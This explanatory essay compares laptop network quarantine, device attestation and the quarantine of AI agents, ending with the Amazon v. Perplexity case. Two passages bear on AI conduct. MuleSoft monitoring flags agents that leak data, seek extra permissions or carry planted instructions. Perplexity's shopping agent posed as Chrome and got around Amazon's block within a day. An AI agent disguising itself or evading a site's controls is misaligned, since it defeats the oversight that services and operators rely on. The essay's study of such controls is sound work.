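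A laptop that meets the rules goes onto the corporate VLAN and gets normal access. If a laptop fails, the server directs the switch to put it on a noncompliant VLAN and sends the laptop instructions for fixing the fault. There it can reach a remediation server, which holds the updates it needs, but not the rest of the company's network. After it installs the updates and sends a new report, the switch moves it to the corporate VLAN. Administrators can instead refuse faulty machines outright, give them full access until a deadline, or only log the fault.

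An employee can do little work on a laptop in this quarantine, because it can reach only a repair server. The restriction is tolerable because it is short. Suppose nine in ten faulty laptops are back in use within half an hour and the tenth is out for the whole eight-hour day. Quarantine then preserves about 84% of the day's work on those laptops. Without a repair server, it would preserve almost none and would hardly differ from refusing them access.

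The way out of quarantine is also clearer than in the games. A laptop gets out by passing the check it failed, so its owner does not have to win an appeal or wait for a review.

Both companies' systems kept checking machines after they had joined. Under NAP, a laptop went back into quarantine if its user turned the firewall off, and the software could turn it back on automatically. In two of the three versions of Cisco's system that Cisco Press describes, the network fully rechecked every connected machine every 30 minutes by default. If an administrator began requiring the fix for a dangerous Windows flaw, the new rule would reach every machine already connected within that time.

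Printers, webcams, internet phones and guests' PCs usually lack the reporting software. Cisco let administrators write a separate rule for such machines or scan them from outside for known weaknesses. If an employee deleted the reporting software, the same rule applied to their computer. That rule could be much stricter than the one for machines that report, so deleting the software brought no advantage. Chen and colleagues found that many websites instead give an advantage to agents that pose as browsers.

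### Careless owners and false reports

Admission control protects networks against neglected computers. Microsoft's *About NAP*, a page for developers, states that the system is "not designed to secure a network from malicious users". NAP would not stop an authorised employee with a fully patched laptop from uploading a malicious program. A good report showed that the laptop met the company's rules, but it did not show what the user intended.

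An admission check that relies on a device's report about itself can fail if the report is false. In 2008 several manufacturers were selling admission systems that did not work well together, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was preparing a common way to exchange reports. *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008), also known as RFC 5209, set out the requirements but excluded "lying endpoints", devices that misreport their own condition. It states that for the scheme to work, the company has to trust each device to describe itself accurately. It also acknowledges that malware could corrupt the report and that a dangerous machine might then pass the check and join the network.

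Sangster and colleagues left detecting such malware to other bodies, including an industry group that works on hardware-backed checks. They did address machines that submit a healthy machine's report as their own, and recommended tying each report cryptographically to the connection that delivers it. This shows where a report came from, but the report can still be false.

A company could tolerate this gap because it usually owned the laptops, chose the reporting software and could discipline an employee who tampered with it. Most people with an out-of-date antivirus program had no reason to hide that, especially when the network would update the program for them.

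In Microsoft's example, every noncompliant computer goes onto the same quarantine VLAN, so the machines least able to resist a worm share a network. If one of them is already infected, it may infect others while they wait for their updates. Microsoft mentions an alternative in which administrators limit quarantined machines to listed addresses and ports, and listing only the repair servers could help keep the machines from reaching one another. Neither Microsoft nor Cisco seems to have published figures on infections inside quarantine, so it is hard to tell how often they happened.

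NAP could also work without moving machines. A server issued a health certificate to each compliant computer, and computers used these certificates to decide which others they would communicate with. Microsoft rated this the strongest form of enforcement. The weakest form restricted a machine through its assigned network address, and Microsoft conceded that this had no effect on a machine set up to get round it. The weakest form may still have been enough for employees who had only forgotten to keep their machines compliant.

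### Why Microsoft dropped its system

Microsoft deprecated NAP in Windows Server 2012 R2, keeping the feature for the time being but planning to remove it. The decision "surprised many", according to *Upgrading Your Skills to MCSA Windows Server 2012 R2* (2014), a chapter from a Microsoft exam guide. The official notice, *Features Removed or Deprecated in Windows Server 2012 R2*, gives no reason and only lists alternatives, including Microsoft's remote access products and other companies' software.

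Low demand is the most likely reason Microsoft dropped Network Access Protection (NAP). Hicks (2015), in *DirectAccess Windows 10 and Network Access Protection (NAP)*, reported that very few companies had adopted NAP and that Microsoft had removed it completely from Windows Server 2016. NAP also took some effort to run. Microsoft warned that combining several enforcement methods made a deployment harder to manage, and TechTarget's *Avoiding access issues with Microsoft Network Access Protection* describes how configuration mistakes could lock out people who needed access. These difficulties may have kept companies away, though nobody at Microsoft appears to have confirmed this.

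Microsoft had also removed the NAP components from Windows 10, which caused false positives at companies that required a NAP report from every computer using DirectAccess, Microsoft's remote access system. Hicks explains that laptops with Windows 7 or 8 could still connect, but those with Windows 10 could not, however well patched they were. These companies could not exempt only the Windows 10 machines, so they had to turn the check off or run a second system without it.

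Microsoft later moved the check from the network to the individual resource. *Napping Update*, a Microsoft blog post for administrators who had used NAP, describes an early version called conditional access. If an employee jailbreaks an iPad, which removes Apple's restrictions on what it can run, the company can block it from email and stored files. As with NAP, fixing the problem restores access, but the check no longer depends on the device being connected to the office network, which suits people who work from home or on a phone.

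Conditional access is part of an approach called zero trust, in which a device is not trusted merely because it is inside the network. Microsoft sums up the principles as verifying explicitly, granting the least access needed and assuming that somebody has already broken in. A person or program requests an access token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and Entra checks the company's rules before issuing it. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, each token identifies one holder and one resource, so a token for the mail server does not open the payroll system. Under NAP, by contrast, a single decision covered access to the whole network.

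Entra applies its rules again when somebody requests a new token, typically because the old one has expired or because of a critical event. Until then, the holder can usually keep using its current token. Entra therefore falls slightly short of checking every request, which is how people often describe zero trust. A program that reaches a resource with an API key, a fixed secret that works like a password, skips Entra's check altogether.

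### Quarantine for a company's own agents

Microsoft has extended Conditional Access to the agents that companies run themselves. An administrator can label each agent with an approval status, for which Microsoft suggests values such as New, In_Review, HR_Approved and Finance_Approved. The administrator labels the company's resources in a similar way and writes a rule that matches the two sets of labels, so that an agent with HR approval can read personnel files but not financial records. Microsoft's *Deploy Attribute-Based Conditional Access Policies for Agents* warns that such a rule blocks miscategorized agents as well as unapproved ones.

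The labels have no effect by themselves. Until a company sets a blocking rule, Entra grants agents' token requests and treats a new agent the same as one that has been through every review. Entra can also keep issuing tokens to an agent it has rated high-risk, for example because the agent has started probing unfamiliar resources, if no rule uses the rating. Microsoft gives instructions for blocking every agent except those on an approved list, and advises administrators to start in report-only mode, which only records what the rule would have blocked.

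An approval reflects the agent as it was when somebody reviewed it. If a developer later rewrites the agent's instructions, the label stays the same, so the company would need attestation or a new review to catch the change.

Agents mostly cannot regain full access automatically, as a laptop can. When an agent acts for an employee who has signed in, Entra can require the employee to confirm their identity again, for instance with a code on a phone, and then let the agent continue. An agent that runs by itself has nobody to do this. For agents that use their own identity, Microsoft states that "there's no remediation" and that blocking is the only option.

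Some agents have user accounts like those of employees, and a company can require these agents to run on a machine that meets its security rules. But many agents run directly in Microsoft's cloud and have no machine to check. Unless the administrator limits the rule to agents that run on a machine, it blocks the others "with no path to compliance", as Microsoft puts it. This puts them in the same position as the Windows 10 laptops that could not send a NAP report.

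In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, users can still see a quarantined agent, but nobody can use it until an administrator releases it. There is no partial quarantine. Microsoft suggests quarantine for agents that violate data policies or lack compliance documents, and expects administrators to release them after a risk assessment and repairs. The quarantine command fails on an older type of chatbot but still returns a code that indicates success, so an administrator who does not test the result could believe that the chatbot has stopped when it is still answering people.

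MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting company systems, requires a person to review any flags on an agent before it is quarantined. Its customers send their agents' calls to AI models through a gateway, and MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies for that gateway. The first scans the traffic for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, planted instructions and anything else the customer has defined, and flags the agent responsible. A reviewer then looks through the agent's history and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent. To quarantine it, the reviewer applies the second policy, which cuts the agent off from its model so that it cannot plan or act. If the reviewer has made a mistake, restoring access takes seconds.

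Under MuleSoft's instructions, a flagged agent keeps working until somebody reviews it. If it leaks one customer record a minute, it will leak 120 during a two-hour wait. Activision does the reverse, restricting suspicious Call of Duty players before it reviews them. MuleSoft's order makes more sense where most alarms are false and the agents do important work, and Activision's where harm builds up quickly. Read-only access during the review would reduce both the harm from a bad agent and the disruption from a false alarm, but MuleSoft's instructions do not include it.

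Copilot Studio and MuleSoft therefore offer exclusion that is easy to reverse, and neither keeps an agent partly useful as a restricted tier would. Under NAP, a laptop had to pass the check again before it rejoined the network, but an administrator can release an agent in these products without the software testing it. Microsoft warns that if somebody mistakenly or maliciously re-enables an agent that a company has disabled in Entra, the agent regains all its old permissions without a new approval.

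Microsoft has also used "quarantine" for a much milder restriction. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators would be able to quarantine unsanctioned agents, so that users could not find them and the agents could not connect to other agents or company resources. The "quarantined collection" in Entra's agent registry is less restrictive. According to Microsoft's documentation, agents in the collection cannot look up users or other agents, but separate rules determine what they may access, so an agent that already had another agent's address might still be able to contact it. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that the registry and collections pages would close on 1 May 2026, leaving Agent 365, a newer product, as the single place to manage agents.

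That month Microsoft (2026) described a way to find agents that employees run on company Windows machines without approval, starting with one called OpenClaw, and to block the common ways of running it. This excludes a whole type of software. Like the owner of the unpatched laptop, the employee who installs such an agent is an insider who is probably careless and whose machine the company controls.

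A company can more easily justify completely stopping its own agent than someone else's. The lost work is the company's own, and the company can check the logs and fix the fault or replace the agent. Entra also requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group responsible for it, so there should be someone to contact.

### Agents that a company cannot repair

A stranger's agent is more like a guest's laptop in a coffee shop, which Sangster and colleagues gave as an example of their scheme's limits. They meant it for networks whose owner also owned the machines, and for contractors who agreed to a company's checks in return for access. They did not expect a coffee shop to inspect its customers' laptops, partly because that could invade the customers' privacy. An agent's instructions may be just as private, since they can contain a customer's budget or a firm's business methods.

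Asking outside agents to report on themselves could even leave a service worse off. Of the marketplace's 1,000 agents, 30 are malicious. Suppose a fifth of the 970 harmless ones run a modified model. If the harmless agents report truthfully and the malicious ones all claim to be unmodified, the marketplace quarantines 194 harmless agents and no malicious ones. Malicious agents then make up about 3.7% of the 806 it admits, up from 3% of the original 1,000. Self-reports are much more useful inside a company, because the company controls the software that produces them.

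Repair is just as hard to transfer from company networks to agents. The marketplace cannot patch a stranger's agent or correct its instructions, so a quarantine that allowed only repair would have the same effect as a refusal and cost more to run. The marketplace can still tell the operator what to fix. NAP's replies to a faulty laptop included instructions for meeting the rules, and a marketplace's refusal could likewise explain that the customer must sign in or that the agent needs a certain credential.

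Attackers will read these messages too. The marketplace can mostly avoid this problem by publishing only requirements that are harder for attackers to meet than for customers. For example, a real customer can sign in to an established account in a few seconds, but a fraudster first has to steal one or build one up. A precise description of what triggers the fraud detector would help the fraudster far more.

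The marketplace could use report-only mode without anyone else's cooperation. For a few weeks, it could record which agents a new rule would have blocked while still processing their orders, then count how many of those orders ended in a failed payment or a dispute. It could then estimate the rule's false positives before they affected any customers, though some fraud might get through during the trial.

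Suppliers' and contractors' agents are the best candidates for the full sequence of check, restriction, repair and readmission. A contract can require the operator to declare changes to the model or instructions, accept repeated checks and fix faults by a deadline, and a known company risks losing business if it cheats. Even with a contract, a supplier may unknowingly pass on a false report from its agent if an attacker has broken into the supplier's systems, so the receiving company would need evidence that the attacker could not alter.

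## Phones, browsers and game PCs that must prove they are unaltered

Phones can already produce a report on their own software that an intruder cannot easily rewrite, which is evidence that a supplier's agent lacks. Manufacturers build a protected area into the hardware and keep signing keys there, out of reach of the main operating system. Google tried to bring a similar check to web browsers in 2023, and some game companies now require one on PCs. These checks, called attestation, test whether somebody has altered a machine, and services use the result to guess whether its user means harm.

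### How an Android phone proves its condition

Android apps can get this evidence through Google's Play Integrity API, which handles more than 20 billion checks a day, according to Google.

Suppose a customer uses a bank's app to send €200. When the phone started, the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, checked the system's signature. The phone's hardware recorded the result and whether the owner had unlocked the bootloader to install a different system. When the customer presses "send", the app requests a verdict and includes a short code computed from the payment details. The phone signs its record with a key that Google has placed in the protected hardware. Google's servers check the signature and return an encrypted token. The bank's server decrypts the token and checks that the code matches this payment, which prevents an attacker from using a copied token to approve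 a different one. The server then reads the verdict.

This is much stronger than the reports in Microsoft's NAP, which a laptop's own software wrote. But *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that current mobile systems measure software only as it loads, not while it runs, so an attacker who breaks into the app afterwards can go unnoticed.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels for recent phones. A phone receives every level it qualifies for.

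| Level | What the phone has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Everything the device level requires, plus security updates from the last year | A maintained phone with its maker's software |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a maker's system that Google has certified | The same phone after two years without updates |
| Basic | That it is a physical Android device with a working hardware key | A phone with an unlocked bootloader or an uncertified system |
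| No level | Nothing | An emulated phone running on a server |

Google lets developers decide what their apps do at each level. Its *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends that they first collect verdicts without acting on them, much as Microsoft recommends report-only mode, and then choose from a range of responses such as "Allow with limits" and "Allow with limits after CAPTCHA completion". Google recommends that, where possible, apps challenge a risky user before a valuable action instead of denying access. It also suggests extra identity checks for users who create an account on a less trusted phone, or letting users of such phones play together on one game server, which would be a separate pool like the ones for suspected cheaters.

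Users can fix many of the faults that make a phone lose a verdict. Google (2025) describes prompts that an app can show to help them do so, for example by updating Google's software or dealing with known malware. But a phone with an uncertified operating system cannot reach the device level through these prompts unless its owner replaces the system.

The default verdict also includes only the device level from the table, and developers have to opt in to see the other two levels. A developer who doesn't opt in sees the same missing label for a carefully maintained phone with an uncertified system and for an emulator run by a fraudster.

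### What apps do with the verdicts

*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for traces of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. The share was similar for banking apps, at 89.7%, and three-quarters of those with traces relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. These apps presumably still work because they never depended on the check or because they let everyone through when it fails. The huge number of daily checks probably comes from a small group of very popular apps.

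Some developers may not have chosen the check. Of 7,323 apps that contained Play Integrity's code, 2,393 had it only in third-party components, such as login or CAPTCHA services. The researchers examined code in the apps, which does not reveal what a company's server does with a verdict, so their figures don't show how many apps grade their responses and how many simply refuse phones that fail.

Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* states that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. This comparison doesn't show that Play Integrity caused much of the difference, because the two groups of apps also differ in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found that 94% of the apps that call Play Integrity also use at least one other defence. Among banking apps, 86% of those that call Play Integrity look for signs that the owner has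 taken full control of the phone, compared with 52% of those that don't call it.

### The complaint from GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. It passes the basic check, but Google has not certified it. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that GrapheneOS users cannot pay with Google Wallet and that the project accuses Google of using the checks to keep competitors out. The project has listed other tap-to-pay services in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but there are few in North America, where about 35% of its users live.

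The Dutch bank ASN seems to have begun restricting its app on phones that run GrapheneOS. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects user reports that the app still opens and shows accounts, but has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment scheme, since October 2026. In replies that customers posted, the bank says that alternative systems bypass or replace the standard protections, so it cannot guarantee that payments are secure. Users report that two other banks' apps, Triodos and N26, can make Wero payments on GrapheneOS, which suggests that banks have some choice about whether to block them.

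GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* proposes that apps read the hardware's signed record directly instead of relying on Google's verdict. The record includes a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system, which a bank could compare with a published list of GrapheneOS's keys. The bank would then accept unmodified copies of GrapheneOS and still refuse unknown systems. It would have to update the list as the project adds keys for new phones.

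The company that runs Wero disagrees. In a letter that a user posted, it says the hardware record shows only where a key came from and cannot verify the app or the operating system. Google's documentation supports GrapheneOS on the operating system, describing the record as a way to verify a device's state and obtain "a strong signal of hardware-backed boot integrity". The app is harder to verify. GrapheneOS explains that the record also names the app and its signing key, but this works by extending trust from the hardware through the operating system to the app, so a bank that accepts the record has to trust the operating system's developers. Wero's operator may have good reasons not to judge whether those developers are trustworthy, but those reasons are different from the technical limit it describes.

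### Altered phones and dangerous phones

One customer of a bank might have a recent Pixel with GrapheneOS and last month's security fixes, while another has a phone with its maker's original Android 9, released in 2018, and has installed no fixes for years. For phones this old, the device level doesn't require recent updates, and Google can fall back on software checks when hardware evidence is missing. The older phone can therefore pass a check that the Pixel fails, despite being much easier to attack through known flaws.

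Revolut, a financial app, may be shutting out some phones that receive current security fixes while accepting others that don't. Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports the GrapheneOS project's complaint that some of its users could not log in while the app still supported Android 9. GrapheneOS has an interest in the comparison, and the claim that it strengthens Android's security comes from the project itself. The difference in updates doesn't depend on that claim, because the project's published list covers only phones that still receive proper security fixes.

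The bank's worry is also reasonable, because some owners alter a phone to gain root access (full control over the system), and a malicious program with the same access could read the bank app's data. "Uncertified" covers both that phone and the well-kept Pixel, so the bank will refuse both unless it learns to tell them apart.

Criminals can also use unaltered phones. Google warns that large-scale abusers commonly generate valid verdicts on real phones and pass them to bots running elsewhere. It offers apps a measure of how many verdicts a phone has recently requested, which can expose a phone that serves hundreds of bots. It also lets an app record three yes-or-no marks about a phone, which survive a factory reset, so an abuser can't erase them by wiping the phone. Both tools track how a phone has been used, and they work whether or not its software has been altered.

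So alteration is some evidence of malice, but its strength depends on how much more often attackers alter their phones than honest people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters own 1,000 of 100,000 phones, and that 10% of their phones and 1% of the others are altered. The altered group then contains 100 fraudsters and 990 honest customers, so about 9% of it is fraudulent, compared with 1% of all phones. In the marketplace example from the start, that increase would be large enough to justify quarantine, but not exclusion. Refusing all altered phones would turn away about ten honest customers for every fraudster and miss the other 900 fraudsters. Some of the 100 refused fraudsters would also return with a cheap certified phone.

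A modified agent can likewise be mistaken for an unsafe one. If a developer rewrites an agent's instructions so that it ignores commands hidden in web pages, the agent becomes safer but no longer matches the approved version. A check that refuses every mismatch would keep the safer version out until someone approved it.

### Google's plan for browsers

In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) proposed bringing attestation to the web. A website would ask the visitor's browser for a signed token in which an attester, usually the maker of the operating system, stated whether it considered the device trustworthy. Sites could use the token to detect fake accounts, automated ad clicks and cheating in browser games. The engineers hoped attestation would replace fingerprinting, in which sites collect enough details of a visitor's device to follow the person from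 site to site.

They also saw that sites might turn away everyone without a token, including people with unusual operating systems or new browsers. Their possible answer was a holdback. For a small percentage of pairs of device and site, the device would act for a significant time as though it did not support the system. A site that blocked visitors without tokens would then lose some customers with acceptable devices, and it could not tell which ones they were.

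Suppose a site has 100,000 honest visitors with supported devices, 2,000 honest visitors without them, and 3,000 bots that send no tokens. Without a holdback, bots make up 60% of the visitors who arrive without a token. If the site can only admit or block this whole group, blocking is worthwhile once a bot does more than about two-thirds as much damage as an honest visitor is worth. A 5% holdback adds 5,000 honest visitors to the group, which lowers the bots' share to 30% and raises that threshold to about 2.3 times an honest visitor's worth.

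The holdback would therefore have protected unsupported visitors on some sites. Sites where bots do more damage than that, perhaps ticket sellers, would still benefit from blocking everyone without a token, including the 5,000 held-back visitors. The holdback also would not have prevented milder penalties, such as a tedious puzzle for everyone without a token. People with unsupported devices would get the puzzle on every site that used the system this way, compared with about one in twenty of those sites for people with supported devices.

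Bots and other bad actors could also hide in the holdback by sending no attestation, Wiser (2023) wrote in *Intent to Prototype*, the discussion among developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Fraud-detection companies had already told his team that holdbacks would make the system less valuable to them. Rick Byers, one of the people who approve new Chromium features, replied that the same objection applied to every browser without the feature. He suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it if the benefits appeared and the harms did not. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, thought holdbacks would cancel the system's small benefit and still fail to stop sites from locking out particular browsers.

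Other critics objected to the whole idea. *WEI?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that sites would probably block people without an approved system and browser, and that it would be harder for new browsers to get started. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argues that the system would have had to become stricter to do its job. A token that covers only the device shows only that an attacker could afford one acceptable device, which can then produce tokens for many bots. Limiting tokens per device would raise the attacker's costs, but it would not stop someone from cheating in a game with a modified browser. Preventing that would require a token that also covers the browser, its settings and its extensions. Sites that depend on advertising would then have a strong financial reason to demand browsers without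 ad blockers.

This last argument is a prediction, and the explainer said that people could still use extensions and modified browsers. But that is hard to reconcile with one of the explainer's own use cases, because a game site can't rely on a token to detect a cheating browser if that browser can get the same token.

The holdback did not settle these objections, because it was only a partial defence against outright blocking, its designers had not committed to it, and fraud detection companies had a reason to want it small. By the end of July, Byers had written that he would not approve the proposal as it stood. Google abandoned the proposal the same year, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026).

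That September, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of the internet's technical standards, accepted attestation for services that restrict access on purpose but rejected it as a barrier to open ones such as the web and email (IAB, 2023). It said that an open service that uses attestation against fraud should also have a clear alternative for people who can't supply it. On this view, a bank has a better case for checking phones than a news site has for checking browsers.

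Mozilla has since proposed that sites limit how much each visitor can do, instead of checking the visitor's software, because bots do most of their damage through volume. Each visitor would need something scarce, such as a paid subscription or an established account, so that an attacker could not collect thousands of allowances. Cryptography would hide which subscription or account the visitor used. An agent could carry its user's credential and would get no more access than the user. This would not stop a single careful fraudster, but people with altered software would not have to explain the changes.

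### Game PCs and the faulty motherboards

On a PC, a cheat that loads before Windows can hide from software that starts later. Secure Boot reduces this risk by letting the machine start only with software that has an approved signature. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent built into the processor, that can record what loaded at startup and sign the record. Vanguard, Riot Games' anti-cheat system for the shooter Valorant, can require both. Riot restricts PCs it considers "too cheat-capable" and shows the player which settings would lift the restriction. The checklist in Riot's *Error VAN* includes updating Windows, turning on Secure Boot and the TPM, and updating the motherboard's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.

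In December 2025, Riot Games announced that it had found a critical firmware flaw in many motherboards. Some cheaters plug in a card that reads the game's memory directly, without running a program on the PC. A component called the IOMMU is supposed to control which devices can reach the memory. *Riot games motherboard security flaw pc cheaters anti cheat* explains that this protection appeared to be on in the affected boards but had not fully started, so a cheat card could get in before Vanguard was running. HotHardware's *Major UEFI Flaw Enables Game Cheats* reports that Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock worked with Riot on updates.

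According to *Riot Games is making an anti-cheat change that could be rough*, Riot first applied the new requirement only to players whose PCs it described as "too similar to cheaters who get around security features". It was also considering the same rule for everyone in Valorant's top ranks. A player who received the restriction was excluded from the game until they installed the new firmware.

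The owners of these PCs may have altered nothing. The boards left the factory with the flaw, and fixing it meant changing the firmware. A check that only compared each board's firmware with the version its maker had shipped would have approved the faulty boards and flagged the repaired ones. A sensible check needs a list of versions known to be good, and somebody has to update that list whenever a flaw is found.

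For most players, the fix was clearer than anything Valve or Activision offers players with low trust scores or suspected accounts. But it depended on the manufacturer, and owners of older PCs might never get an update. Gigabyte published a release schedule by type of board. Updating firmware is also more daunting than installing antivirus software, and Riot Games warns that wrong settings can stop a computer from starting.

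It is hard to say how much cheating such requirements prevent. Riot said the flaw would have nullified every existing defence against these cards had it gone unnoticed, but that statement includes no count of cheaters. PC Gamer's *You won't be able to play Valorant until you update your motherboard* notes that nobody knew how long cheaters had been using the technique. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes the best comparison in the research, a study that tried a range of attacks on 11 popular shooters. Only Valorant and Fortnite consistently blocked or detected most of them, while systems without deep access to Windows let many early-startup attacks through. Both games combine several defences, so the study does not show how much Secure Boot or a TPM adds, and test attacks are not the same as cheating in real matches.

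### When a graded verdict becomes a refusal

Google's Play Integrity doesn't block anyone itself, since each app decides what to do. The effect on users depends on what they need the app for. A banking app that shows a balance but refuses payments still has most of its features, but it is no help to someone trying to pay in a shop. Activision puts PCs that fail its hardware check in a pool with few players, which has nearly the same effect.

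A shared verdict makes this worse. If ten banks each judged GrapheneOS for themselves, some would probably accept it, and a refused customer could switch. If all ten require Google's device level, one certification decision can shut that customer out of all of them. A customer whom every service refuses for the same reason has nowhere else to go, and the marketplace example left this out by treating each refusal as a separate loss.

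Google can also change which phones an app accepts without the app's developer doing anything. In May 2025 it began to require a security update from the past year for recent phones to reach the strong level, and it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. An app that already required the strong level would have started refusing roughly one in seven of the recent phones it used to accept. Google published code that lets developers keep the old definition, but they had to know about the change and act on it.

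Companies have little commercial reason to make exceptions in their apps for small groups. Suppose 0.5% of a bank's customers use uncertified systems, and supporting them means maintaining a list of keys and taking responsibility for any resulting fraud. The bank may save money by losing these customers, even if nearly all are honest. A holdback, which withholds attestation from a random share of ordinary devices, changes that calculation because a service that refuses unverified devices would also lose some of its ordinary customers. Play Integrity's published guidance contains nothing like it.

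While a service is still collecting verdicts without enforcing them, it can test whether its rule would quarantine users or exclude them. It can show repair instructions to users who would fail, then count how many pass a week later. If most do, the rule works like the quarantine for unpatched laptops, but if hardly any do, enforcing it would in effect exclude them.

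## Shops, banks and airlines that block customers' agents

The agents that shops, banks and airlines turned away in 2025 and 2026 were doing what their makers had designed them to do, at a customer's request, and in the most prominent cases the service knew who had made them. Most had not failed any test, unlike a phone with an uncertified system, which fails a technical test even if the test is a poor guide to its owner's intentions.

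The best-documented dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The case reached a federal appeals court, which had to decide whether a shop could use an anti-hacking law to block a customer's agent.

### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024 a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser working in customers' own accounts. Comet was identifying itself as Google Chrome.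 Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

The disguise involved the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when the assistant was active, so the assistant looked to Amazon's servers like a person using Chrome. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had said that a string identifying the assistant would let it block the assistant, so Perplexity had good reason to expect exclusion if it used one.

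Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law.

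On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win, because customers' permission could not replace the permission Amazon had refused. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision under which a website can revoke an outside company's access even if its users consent. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had suspended the injunction by 17 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

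### Why the customer "accesses" Amazon

When the appeals court heard the case in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested one in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. His panel adopted a different analogy on 4 August.

Its reasoning depends on how the assistant works. When a customer asks for a kettle, for example, the browser on the customer's laptop loads a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as which product to click, and the browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the laptop but never with Amazon.

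WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why the judges found Amazon unlikely to win under the CFAA. Following a 2021 Supreme Court decision, they held that to "access" a computer means to enter it, and no Perplexity computer had entered Amazon's. They also held that Perplexity had not entered through the assistant. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer is the person who uses that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Amazon's Californian claim failed for the same reason.

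The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties. If Perplexity's access had violated it, a customer who asked the company's agent to buy something might have been guilty of aiding the violation.

*Power Ventures* looked like a serious obstacle because its facts were similar. In that case, Facebook had blocked an outside company and told it by letter to stop, but the company carried on with its users' consent. The panel didn't overrule that decision. Ropes & Gray explain that the earlier court focused on whether Power Ventures had authorisation and assumed that it accessed Facebook's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without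 first passing through a user's machine. The judges also discussed a browser extension that had passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, and acknowledged that Comet's assistant does more than that.

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers choose the pages and the clicks, even though the customer decides what to buy. The panel thought this was not enough control to count as access, but left open whether more control, or direct communication with Amazon's servers, would be. Courts could therefore treat an agent that runs in its maker's data centre differently from one that runs on a laptop, although both might make the same mistakes. That would be an odd way to sort agents by risk, but the judges were only interpreting a law against computer break-ins.

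The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but the judges expected customers to blame the assistant they had chosen rather than the shop. Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risk was limited. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity had pointed out that the assistant was available for eight months before the injunction without Amazon producing evidence of damage to its reputation. These findings mean that Amazon had not shown enough harm, at an early stage of the case, to justify an emergency order, not that such agents are safe.

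On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues before the district court.

### What Amazon may still do

The appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit any agents, so Amazon may still block them by technical means. Ropes & Gray recommend that websites now rely on bot detection, request limits, and rules that require agents to identify themselves.

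Amazon has lost a legal penalty against companies that evade those measures. If Perplexity alters Comet again to get past a filter, Amazon probably can't use the CFAA to stop it, as long as the traffic goes through the customer's machine. The expected-value model of the marketplace should therefore assume that more excluded agents will get through than would have under the March injunction.

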